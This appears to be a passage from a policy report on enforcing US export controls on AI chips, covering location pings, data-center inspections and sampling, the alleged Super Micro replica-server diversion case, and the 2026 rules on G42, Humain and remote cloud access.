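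Even $12.5 million a year is $12.50 per chip for a fleet of a million, which is trivial next to the price of the hardware. It would be a larger burden for BIS, at nearly a quarter of the agency's 2025 export enforcement budget, which CNAS put at $55 million. These estimates leave out the work of following up on failed checks. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

### How many flags would be real

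The value of location checks depends heavily on how many chips they flag by mistake. Suppose 1 million chips have been exported and 3 percent of them, or 30,000, are in China. If the system flags 80 percent of these, it finds 24,000 and misses 6,000. If it also flags 2 percent of the 970,000 chips elsewhere, that adds 19,400 false alarms. Investigators then have 43,400 flagged chips, of which about 55 percent are in China.

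That would be an excellent set of leads, considering that only 3 percent of chips picked at random would be diverted. But the result changes quickly with the false alarm rate:

| Honest chips flagged | False alarms | Real flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,850 | 24,000 | 83% |
| 2% | 19,400 | 24,000 | 55% |
| 10% | 97,000 | 24,000 | 20% |
| 50% | 485,000 | 24,000 | 5% |

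The last row is roughly what Brass and Aarne feared from an uncalibrated vacuum limit. BIS could do little with half a million flags, so placing and calibrating landmarks matters at least as much as the firmware. Repeated checks would remove many false alarms from temporary congestion, but they would not help a data center whose internet provider always routes traffic indirectly.

Investigators could check flagged chips by site, because chips sit together in data centers. If the 43,400 flagged chips were in groups of 1,000, there would be only about 43 sites to investigate. A bad network route could cause a whole data center to be flagged, but one phone call to the internet provider might clear it. BIS should treat a flag as grounds for asking the owner questions, but not as enough by itself to justify a penalty.

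### Who should run the landmark servers

Nvidia seems well placed to run the servers because it controls the firmware and can recognize its chips' signatures. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, chip makers would set up the landmarks, and BIS would periodically ask exporters or end users to have their chips pinged. But whoever runs the servers decides what counts as a failed check and when to report it, and a chip maker could lose a good customer by reporting one. According to Teter, Nvidia did not report its own block on Megaspeed.

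CSET therefore recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run both the landmark servers and the reporting servers. This would avoid the conflict of interest, and BIS would not have to run a worldwide network itself. Nvidia would still have to supply the firmware and a way to check signatures. The operator would also need a record of where each chip belongs, so every owner would have to report sales and moves.

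Supporters of the Chip Security Act instead emphasize that the bill would keep location data away from the government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would receive the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This may reassure foreign customers, but it leaves each company to judge whether the evidence against its own customer is credible. A third party seems a better choice because it could also keep routine results private while reporting every chip that fails a fixed test.

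CSET wants BIS to first let each responsible company use its preferred method, so that industry can develop and test solutions. BIS could later mandate whichever works best. Feldgoise says the methods should still have to meet all four criteria. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to choose the method least likely to find a problem.

### Objections to location checks

Industry groups doubt that the technology is ready. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a technology lobby group, asked Congress for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in opaque, many-layered systems, and tracking them would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. The H100 prototype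 and the cost estimates weaken this objection, since the infrastructure needed is a few hundred ordinary servers. But nobody has published a test on a large fleet in Southeast Asia, and it would be sensible to run one before a mandate.

The same article's stronger point is that a chip's location reveals little about its user. A timed ping would give the same result for a GPU in Singapore whether it was running cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties.

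Critics also worry about security, comparing location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read private communications. The comparison is weak because a timed reply contains a signature and none of the customer's data. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the reply would not even reveal exactly where the chip is. A more reasonable concern is that any new function that answers outside messages could contain bugs, which is a good argument for keeping the code small and letting outsiders examine it.

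Foreign buyers may be suspicious anyway. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the industry fears that tracking requirements would drive customers to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Supporters reply that location checks could make the US government more willing to approve sales to countries where it now fears diversion. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the customer. For example, a cloud provider in Malaysia that can't otherwise get a license would presumably accept a daily ping to get one.

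The hardest objection is that the method can't locate chips that are offline. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that it works only after someone has installed the chips and connected them to a network, so it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. According to Transformer, that is when most smuggling happens. A chip that goes straight from a port to Shenzhen never has to reply to a landmark, and the only sign of its diversion is that it never checks in.

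A deadline for the first reply, like the enrollment deadline a seller could write into a contract, would at least reveal a missing shipment. The unsigned outline would also require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip, so that fewer chips stop replying for unknown reasons. Some honest data center operators keep their machines off the internet permanently for security and could never meet such a deadline. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to the periodic on-site audits that the Chip Security Act allows as an alternative for them.

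## Inspecting data centers and counting chips

An inspector can check chips that never connect to the internet, including those in servers still in their boxes. BIS already visits sites as part of its end-use checks. These visits are slow and expensive, so CSET proposes using them mainly to follow up on suspicious pings.

### What an inspector does

Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure that BIS officers or private auditors could follow. Before the visit, the company sends its export license, end-use statement, shipping and receiving logs, a map of the racks, and an inventory listing every chip by serial number. It also names the people who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors compare the inventory with license applications and export filings before they arrive, so they know what they should find. At the door, they check the credentials of the people the company named.

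The inspectors then choose chips at random. The company should not learn which ones in advance, since it could make sure that those were in place. At the site, the inspectors find each chosen chip and check its serial number against the list. Because a serial number sticker is easy to move, they also look for signs of tampering and confirm that the machine works.

Serial numbers are quick to read but can be forged, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them for screening and attestation for confirmation. The inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks before asking a GPU to attest. Otherwise, a replica with an ordinary computer inside could forward the nonce to the real GPU in China and display the answer. The inspector can save the signed report and verify it later on another machine. If a chip is too old to attest, a short computing task would at least show that a working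 GPU is there.

Finally, the inspectors take photographs stamped with the time and place, copy the inventory records, and write down every discrepancy along with the company's explanation. BIS could consult these reports when the company next applies for a license.

### Why inspectors need a registry

Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips, sends 200 to China and gives the inspectors an inventory of the other 800. The inspectors will find every listed chip in its rack. To discover that 200 are missing, they need a record that the company didn't write. For most buyers, BIS has only its records of past shipments, not inventory logs like those that Validated End Users keep.

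Avellar and Grunewald therefore want BIS to set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners. BIS could use it to choose the sample itself and to ask about chips that a company left off its inventory. Inspectors could also pick chips from the racks and look up who owns them. This would catch a company that borrowed servers from a neighbor for the day. It would also catch a company that moved the same servers between its data centers ahead of the inspectors, if they identified the chips by attestation rather than by their stickers.

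The registry would depend on owners reporting sales and moves. Avellar and Grunewald would like it to include re-exports from other countries but concede that some foreign governments and companies may not cooperate. Even a partial registry would give inspectors something to compare with the company's list. Without a registry or serial numbers, an inspector can still catch a crude fraud, such as a claim that 5,000 GPUs are installed in a building with room for 500.

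### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a share *p* of a large inventory is missing and they choose *n* chips at random, their chance of choosing at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For example, if 5 percent of the chips are missing, each choice has a 95 percent chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance of this happening 60 times in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. A sample of 60 therefore finds at least one gap about 95 percent of the time. Smaller losses require much larger samples:

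| Share missing | Missing chips out of 100,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |

The number of chips inspectors need to check hardly depends on the size of the inventory. Checking about 300 is enough to detect a 1 percent loss whether the company owns 10,000 chips or a million, so inspections cost much less per chip owned at large companies.

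The formula assumes that each choice is independent, which is not true if inspectors save time by checking whole servers. Many AI servers hold eight GPUs, and a smuggler will usually ship the server intact. Inspectors who open eight servers and read all 64 serial numbers have made only eight independent choices. If 5 percent of the servers are missing, their chance of finding a gap is about 34 percent. They would be much more likely to find one if they chose 60 servers and checked one GPU in each.

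A gap also doesn't prove diversion, because chips break and operators replace them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, if an honest data center's inventory is a year out of date, a sample of 299 chips has roughly a 74 percent chance of including at least one that staff have since replaced. The operator should be able to produce a repair record for it.

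A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of how many chips are missing. If 3 out of 60 sampled chips are gone, the best estimate is 5 percent, but the true share could easily be from 1 to 14 percent. Inspectors who find chips missing without a good explanation should then count every chip.

### Replica servers in the Super Micro case

These calculations hold only if inspectors can tell when a chip is missing. In the $2.5 billion Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put replicas in place of the missing servers.

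According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian buyer, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered the servers and claimed to be the end user. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Prosecutors say the defendants then staged thousands of non-working "dummy" servers at the sites where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones.

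The alleged deception first targeted Super Micro's own compliance staff. They put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space. KION, a California news station, reports an allegation that one auditor received photos and videos of the staged servers while off-site, enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for. Super Micro audited one warehouse full of replica servers in August 2025.

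Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor, and another broker unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men doing this. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

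Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang remains a fugitive.

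On December 8, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen who is a fugitive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao used his companies as a front for server orders meant for Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of these companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Sun's guilty plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible, but they still have to prove their case against the others.

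### Why a larger sample doesn't expose replicas

If a company has replaced 5 percent of its servers with replicas that carry the right serial numbers, an inspector who only reads labels will miss them, whether the inspector checks 60 servers, 299 or all of them.

If the inspector has a 10 percent chance of noticing each replica, a sample of 60 has about a 26 percent chance of exposing the fraud, and reaching 95 percent would take a sample of 598. Even these figures are too optimistic, because the same people probably built all the replicas in the same way, so an inspector who misses the flaw in one is unlikely to see it in the next.

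Testing each server more reliably helps far more than testing more servers. If 90 percent of the servers in a warehouse are replicas, an inspector who switches on two at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that doesn't work. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left Company-1's warehouse for China. If so, a single attestation request there would probably have been enough to detect the replicas.

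Servers in boxes are hard to check because they have no power. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary outlet in most warehouses can supply. The inspector could open a few machines to look for the GPUs, or have them moved under supervision to a data center that can run them. If the company refuses, as someone did when Nvidia's staff asked to open crates at the Malaysian site, BIS should treat the inspection as failed.

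Leaving AI chips in storage for a long time is suspicious in itself, because they lose value as newer models come out and an honest cloud company has a strong reason to install them quickly. The delay can have an innocent cause, such as a data center that is behind schedule, but an inspector can check by visiting the construction site and asking the power company when it will connect the building. A lease is weaker evidence, since prosecutors say the leases in this case were false.

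Avellar and Grunewald also allow for unannounced inspections, which leave a company less time to attach stickers or coach a false assistant. Surprise visits would help less against a company that already kept a warehouse full of replicas for its supplier's auditors.

### Cameras, video walkthroughs and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare site visits with three ways of checking chips without sending an inspector. The effectiveness ratings below are theirs.

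| Method | Main costs | Intrusion | Ways to deceive it | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | Travel and inspectors' time | High | Replicas, moved labels, impostors | High |
| Fixed cameras | Secure cameras and their installation | Moderate, mostly during setup | Synthetic video, replicas | Medium |
| Live video walkthrough | Time of the auditor and the company's staff | Moderate | Synthetic video, replicas | Medium |
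| Random return request | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff | Moderate | Replicas, swapped serial numbers, bringing a chip back from China | High |

The high rating for site visits seems right only if inspectors test the machines. A visit where they just read the labels would deserve a lower rating than a video walkthrough where staff must switch on servers the auditor picks.

Arms inspectors have used fixed cameras for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. In a data center, each camera would sign its video with a key stored in its hardware, so the auditor can tell which camera it came from. Each camera should also be in view of another, which would record anyone who tried to cover or move it.

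These signatures help against recorded or AI-generated video, but someone could still point a genuine camera at a screen or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, a method developed for nuclear sites. A smuggler would have to fool both kinds of sensor at once. Avellar and Grunewald could not find a commercial camera with all the security features they wanted. The closest model has identity certificates, but they couldn't confirm that it records a secure time and location.

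A fixed camera can't record a serial number inside a closed server, so it is most useful after a thorough visit, when it can show that nobody has removed the servers since. In the Super Micro case, surveillance footage showed the alleged preparations, which an inspector arriving afterward would have missed.

In a live walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to turn left, open the third rack and hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or generate a convincing fake in time. The auditor has to stay in control throughout, because a company that chooses the photos and videos itself, like the ones Sun allegedly supplied to the absent auditor, can leave out whatever it wants to hide.

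Live video is also a cheap way to follow up a failed ping. The auditor could ask to see the flagged chip the same day, then have the employee disconnect the server and enter a new nonce by hand. The signed reply would confirm the chip's identity, and the video would give some evidence of where it is. That evidence is weaker than an inspector's own observation because the employee might be filming a similar room in another country.

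A random return request avoids this problem by bringing the chip to the inspector. BIS would choose a serial number from the registry and order the owner to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chip and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. If the chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never arrived, BIS would investigate or send inspectors.

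Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. This is good evidence but not proof, because a direct flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, and someone could carry a GPU back in a suitcase. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established carrier, such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to ship the chip from the wrong country. A smuggler could still easily bring one chip back by hand and give it to the carrier in Malaysia, but bringing 20 at once past customs officers at both ends would be much riskier.

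Replicas should fail this test if embassy staff do more than read the label. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could put the requested serial number on a different chip or send in a replica. Staff would need equipment to power up the GPU and request attestation, as well as secure storage and training. To limit the expense, BIS could start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

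Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption for owners, because a data center with 2,000 GPUs already replaces about nine a year. But BIS would have to request about 60 chips from that data center to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent loss, which is more than six times the number it usually replaces in a year. A company with 100,000 GPUs replaces about 450 a year, so another 60 would add little disruption. In newer systems such as the GB200, GPUs share a board with a processor, so the owner may have to remove more than the chip BIS requested.

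BIS could ask small companies for only two or three chips at a time and combine the requests with video checks. Even a few requests would worry a smuggler who had sent most of the shipment to China. If 80 percent of a buyer's chips are gone, three randomly chosen chips have a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

### Trackers in shipments

Inspections and return requests usually begin after delivery, but a chip can disappear on the way. The trackers that US authorities hide in some shipments can help detect this. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* cites an August 2025 report in which Reuters could not establish how widely officials used the trackers or which agencies were responsible, though Reuters named BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI as possible participants.

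Dell said it was unaware of any government trackers in its shipments. Nvidia said it does not put secret tracking devices in its products, but officials could still add them later. According to Reason, the authorities need a warrant or the company's consent to install trackers, and with a warrant they can do so without the company's knowledge. The need for a warrant would make trackers unsuitable for routine checks on every export.

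A tracker can reveal the warehouse where smugglers repack the goods, and investigators can then watch for other shipments there. In the scheme that prosecutors describe, the logistics company moved the servers into unmarked boxes, so a tracker in the original packaging would have stayed behind, while one inside a server could have continued to China unless someone found it. Finding a tracker would also warn the smugglers, whereas BIS can compare customs records without alerting them.

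### Who would carry out the inspections

Avellar and Grunewald wrote in the summer of 2026 that BIS was struggling to carry out even its existing checks because of its small budget and outdated technology. The $450 million that the administration requested for fiscal 2027 would help, but it covers the whole agency, including the staff who write rules and process licenses, while the $55 million budget of 2025 was for enforcement alone.

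Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 foreign data centers hold controlled chips and that each visit takes two officers a week, including travel and the report. Visiting every site once a year would take 2,000 officer-weeks, or about 44 full-time officers. A government could probably staff that, but the chips could leave the day after the annual visit. BIS would get more from the same officers by sending them mainly to sites with failed pings, suspicious trade records or unexplained gaps in the registry.

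The accredited private auditors that Avellar and Grunewald propose for customer checks could also do many of the remaining inspections, including visiting data centers, directing video walkthroughs and selecting chips for return. No such system exists yet. If exporters or data center operators paid for the audits, inspections could increase with exports without Congress having to fund more officers. Local auditors could also reach a data center in Malaysia faster and more cheaply than an officer from Washington.

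An auditor that depends on a company for business may be reluctant to report its violations. The allegation about the "friendly" auditor shows how an audit could be compromised even if the company under inspection doesn't formally pay the auditor. BIS could reduce the risk by assigning auditors itself, rotating them between companies and having its own officers repeat a small random share of their inspections. An auditor that certified a warehouse of replicas would lose its accreditation and could face penalties.

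Neither BIS nor a private auditor can enter a data center in another country without permission. BIS could make access a condition of the export license, and a seller could put it in the contract. The condition should include the right to open boxes, switch on machines and remove a chip, because an inspector who may only look at the servers can't tell a good replica from a real one. Some foreign governments may object to American inspections on their territory and might be more willing to accept local auditors.

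Inspectors also have to look beyond the places that companies declare. A data center in Malaysia may pass every inspection while its owner sends other servers, which were never on its inventory, straight from the port to China. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities. It later began using a wider range of information about each country. For chips, that means using sales records, customs data and tips to decide where to look.

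## Limiting the countries and customers that may use the hardware

A data center can pass every inspection and still rent its chips to a company that is not allowed to buy them. For example, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore could run GPUs in Malaysia and rent them to a developer in China, which could train a model on them and sell access to customers in Brazil.

A regional deployment control is a technical, contractual or licensing limit on the countries where hardware may run or from which people may use it. Most such controls act on only one or two of these four places:

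| What the control limits | Main tools | Who applies them | Usual way around them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chip stands | License condition, sales contract, cloud-region setting | BIS, sellers, cloud customers | Moving the chip |
| Where its operator has its headquarters | License requirement, ownership check | BIS, sellers | A front company |
| Where its user sits | Network restriction, customer identity check | Cloud providers | A proxy or a foreign subsidiary |
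| Where the resulting model is offered | Terms of service, blocked countries | Model developers and hosting companies | Another hosting company |

### What chip makers and cloud providers offer

Nvidia's data center GPUs are not region-locked. A chip sold for use in Malaysia works just as well in Shenzhen, which is why smugglers can find buyers for it. The compute zones in Fleet Intelligence are labels that do not stop a chip from running elsewhere. A chip maker therefore has to use its sales contracts to limit where its GPUs go.

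Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers choose the region where the machines they rent are located, and a customer's administrators can forbid staff to use any other region. Companies often use these settings to keep data in a country whose laws they have to follow. But the settings don't restrict where users log in from, so a developer in Shenzhen could rent machines in a Malaysian region.

A provider can also refuse connections from Chinese internet addresses, but users can easily get around this with a proxy. Address blocking is also a poor match for US rules, which mostly depend on where a company has its headquarters. It would allow an engineer in a restricted Chinese company's Singapore office to connect, but block an unrestricted customer's American employee on a business trip to Shanghai. Checking the customer's identity and ownership is much closer to what the rules require.

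US chip controls hardly limit where a finished model may be offered. The January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but BIS removed it in November 2026. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026), a commentary written with CSET's Feldgoise and Dohmen, reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that American providers run Chinese models on American chips for users around the world. The commentary argues that this brings Chinese developers users and revenue and undermines Washington's aim of leading in models as well as chips. Restricting where these models are offered would be difficult, because anyone can download the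 weights of an open model and host it somewhere else.

### Country tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious US attempt to limit how many chips each country could have, in effect sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allied countries. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), companies based there could apply to become "universal" Validated End Users, which would let them put chips in other countries, within limits on where their computing power was located. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, were in the middle tier. Companies there could apply for "national" status, with limits on total computing power. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Companies based there could get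 neither status.

The tiers' limits depended on both where a chip was located and where its operator was based, so an American company operating in Abu Dhabi could get better terms than an Emirati company there.

The rule also dealt with rented computing. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, one of its license exceptions required buyers to sign a certification that covered passing on computing power through cloud access. For large orders, BIS had to receive the certification before the first shipment. The cutoff was 253 million in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so the cutoff was about 16,000 H100s.

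BIS never enforced the rule, which it dropped amid protests from industry and allied governments and formally rescinded in November 2026.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

The Trump administration negotiated with individual governments instead. In May 2025, the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its planned size as 5 gigawatts, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium building the campus.

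On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each company to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The word "equivalent" suggests that they could buy a different mix of chips with the same total capacity.

Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was discussing these with the companies and would monitor compliance, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Commerce did not spell out the requirements in its announcement, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended making them public. Unless Commerce publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether they only concern the security of the buildings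 or also limit who may rent the chips.

The published criteria for Validated End Users give some idea of what BIS might ask for. In the version of the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, a data center operator needs a good record, or a credible plan, on physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting, export compliance and human rights. It must also have no ties to the military and military-intelligence users defined in the regulations. G42 and Humain may have agreed to similar terms or much looser ones.

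BIS then stopped requiring licenses for G42 altogether. In July 2026, it moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which gets more favorable treatment (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE's government agencies and US companies operating there, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, no longer need licenses for AI chips. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies G42 and its subsidiary Core42 as the only Emirati commercial companies on the approved list. The change does not help Humain, which is Saudi.

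The 35,000-chip ceiling therefore no longer limits G42. A license's conditions also apply only to chips shipped under that license, so it is unclear which security and reporting duties apply to the chips G42 now receives without a license.

BIS kept one strong source of leverage over G42 and Core42. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains that both must "become U.S. companies" by April 10, 2027, to keep their approval. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* and Steptoe say the approval expires automatically on April 6. Becoming a U.S. company would make G42 easier to sue, fine and prosecute. But if BIS judges nationality by headquarters, as it does in its other chip rules, G42 could qualify without moving its data centers, engineers or customers.

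There is little public evidence of how many chips either company has received or what BIS has checked. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus are finished and have a combined capacity of 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is only now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling. At roughly 2 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the server, 35,000 GPUs would need about 70 megawatts, so the buildings could power far more GPUs than the original approval allowed, but their capacity doesn't show how many are installed. BIS could publish the number of chips delivered and the date of its last inspection without revealing security arrangements.

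Critics of the approvals worry less about chips being taken off the campus than about who rents the computing power. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports their fear that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing, which G42 could do without moving any chips.

### Renting restricted chips from abroad

For years, renting advanced chips remotely was mostly legal. In 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips would have required a license. Since 2023, a Chinese company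 has needed a license to buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia, but it could rent thousands of them from another company's data center nearby.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed as providing computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Evidence that Chinese customers used Megaspeed's chips is therefore not enough to show that anyone smuggled them.

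The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the law on November 19, 2026. It regulates what the hardware is used for, rather than declaring cloud computing itself an export. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that gives "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator has to get the license.

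Because the control applies worldwide, it should cover G42, even though ordinary shipments to G42 need no license. BIS will decide applications case by case, so it can approve a rental with conditions.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, which draw roughly a megawatt. Newer chips have higher TPP scores, so fewer of them are needed to reach the threshold. Most cloud customers will never come near it. But the threshold counts chips, not hours, so a customer could stay below it by running 700 H100s all year and still use about 6.1 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported spending about 2.8 million GPU-hours on training V3, its main model of late 2024. Leading models now take much more computing power, so the threshold should hinder frontier developers more than capable developers somewhat behind them.

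A customer might also try to stay under the limit by splitting its demand among providers. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the chips in linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as one system, so renting 700 H100s in each of two linked buildings exceeds the limit. Renting 700 from each of five unrelated companies might not exceed it, and none of the companies would necessarily know about the other rentals. Training a single model across all five is awkward because the connections between them are slow, but running a finished model for users or doing many small experiments is easy to divide.

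It's also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately. Wiley describes the threshold in terms of computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If each customer has its own allowance, a data center could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without needing a license.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption spares much ordinary business, but it is also an obvious cover story. A GPU used to rank videos can be switched to training a language model the same day, and the provider may be unable to tell if the tenant encrypts its work.

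Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, and the old advisory opinions give operators a good argument that they were following the law as BIS had explained it.

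The details may still change, as BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster says companies should raise the threshold and the way BIS combines linked sites. Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. BIS wrote the November rule for foreign data centers, and a chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents has never been exported, so the bill could matter for data centers inside the United States.

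### Checking cloud customers

Data center operators now have to investigate their customers, largely with the methods that chip exporters use to vet hardware buyers. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted countries. But a cloud provider has to keep checking, because a customer that rents eight GPUs in January can ask for 1,000 in March, or a Chinese company can buy that customer in between.

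A sensible provider would add up the GPUs that each customer and its affiliates rent, and focus most of its vetting on those approaching the threshold. A student renting one GPU needs little more than a valid payment card. A two-month-old company that wants 2,000 should have to name its owners and explain what it is building and where the money comes from. If the customer is a cloud company, the provider also has to ask about that company's customers, because the rule covers indirect access.

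BIS had already asked for this kind of screening in January 2026, when it began reviewing applications for certain chips bound for China case by case. It made approval depend partly on the Chinese recipients vetting their own cloud customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). BIS says in the Federal Register that the purpose is to prevent remote access by unauthorized parties. Another condition limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. An exporter can use its own sales records to prove that it met the volume limit, but it will have a much harder time proving that a data center in China turned away a Chinese military institute.

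Before the November rule, Avellar and Grunewald suggested that cloud providers could run the same line-of-business check as chip sellers if cloud access came under export regulations. The check might catch a furniture importer that wants 3,000 GPUs, but almost any software company can now give a plausible reason for needing a large number.

They rate compute provisioning audits, a newer idea, as medium in effectiveness. An auditor examines how much computing capacity a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. BIS could use the results to find customers above the threshold and to check whether the provider's customer list is complete.

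Such an audit could expose a hidden tenant. Suppose a data center has 8,000 H100s, and its invoices and account records show customers using 6,500 of them, which leaves 1,500 supposedly idle. At about 1.3 kilowatts each, 6,500 busy GPUs need about 8.5 megawatts, plus a little for the idle ones. If the electricity meter shows the servers drawing 10.4 megawatts, all 8,000 are busy, and someone who does not appear in the records is using 1,500 GPUs, about twice the BIS threshold.

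The auditor could also select a few racks and ask the provider to show which account is using each GPU at that moment. This would be hard to fake on short notice if the auditor can look at the scheduling software directly. The audit doesn't require reading the customer's data, so it works even when the customer encrypts its workload.

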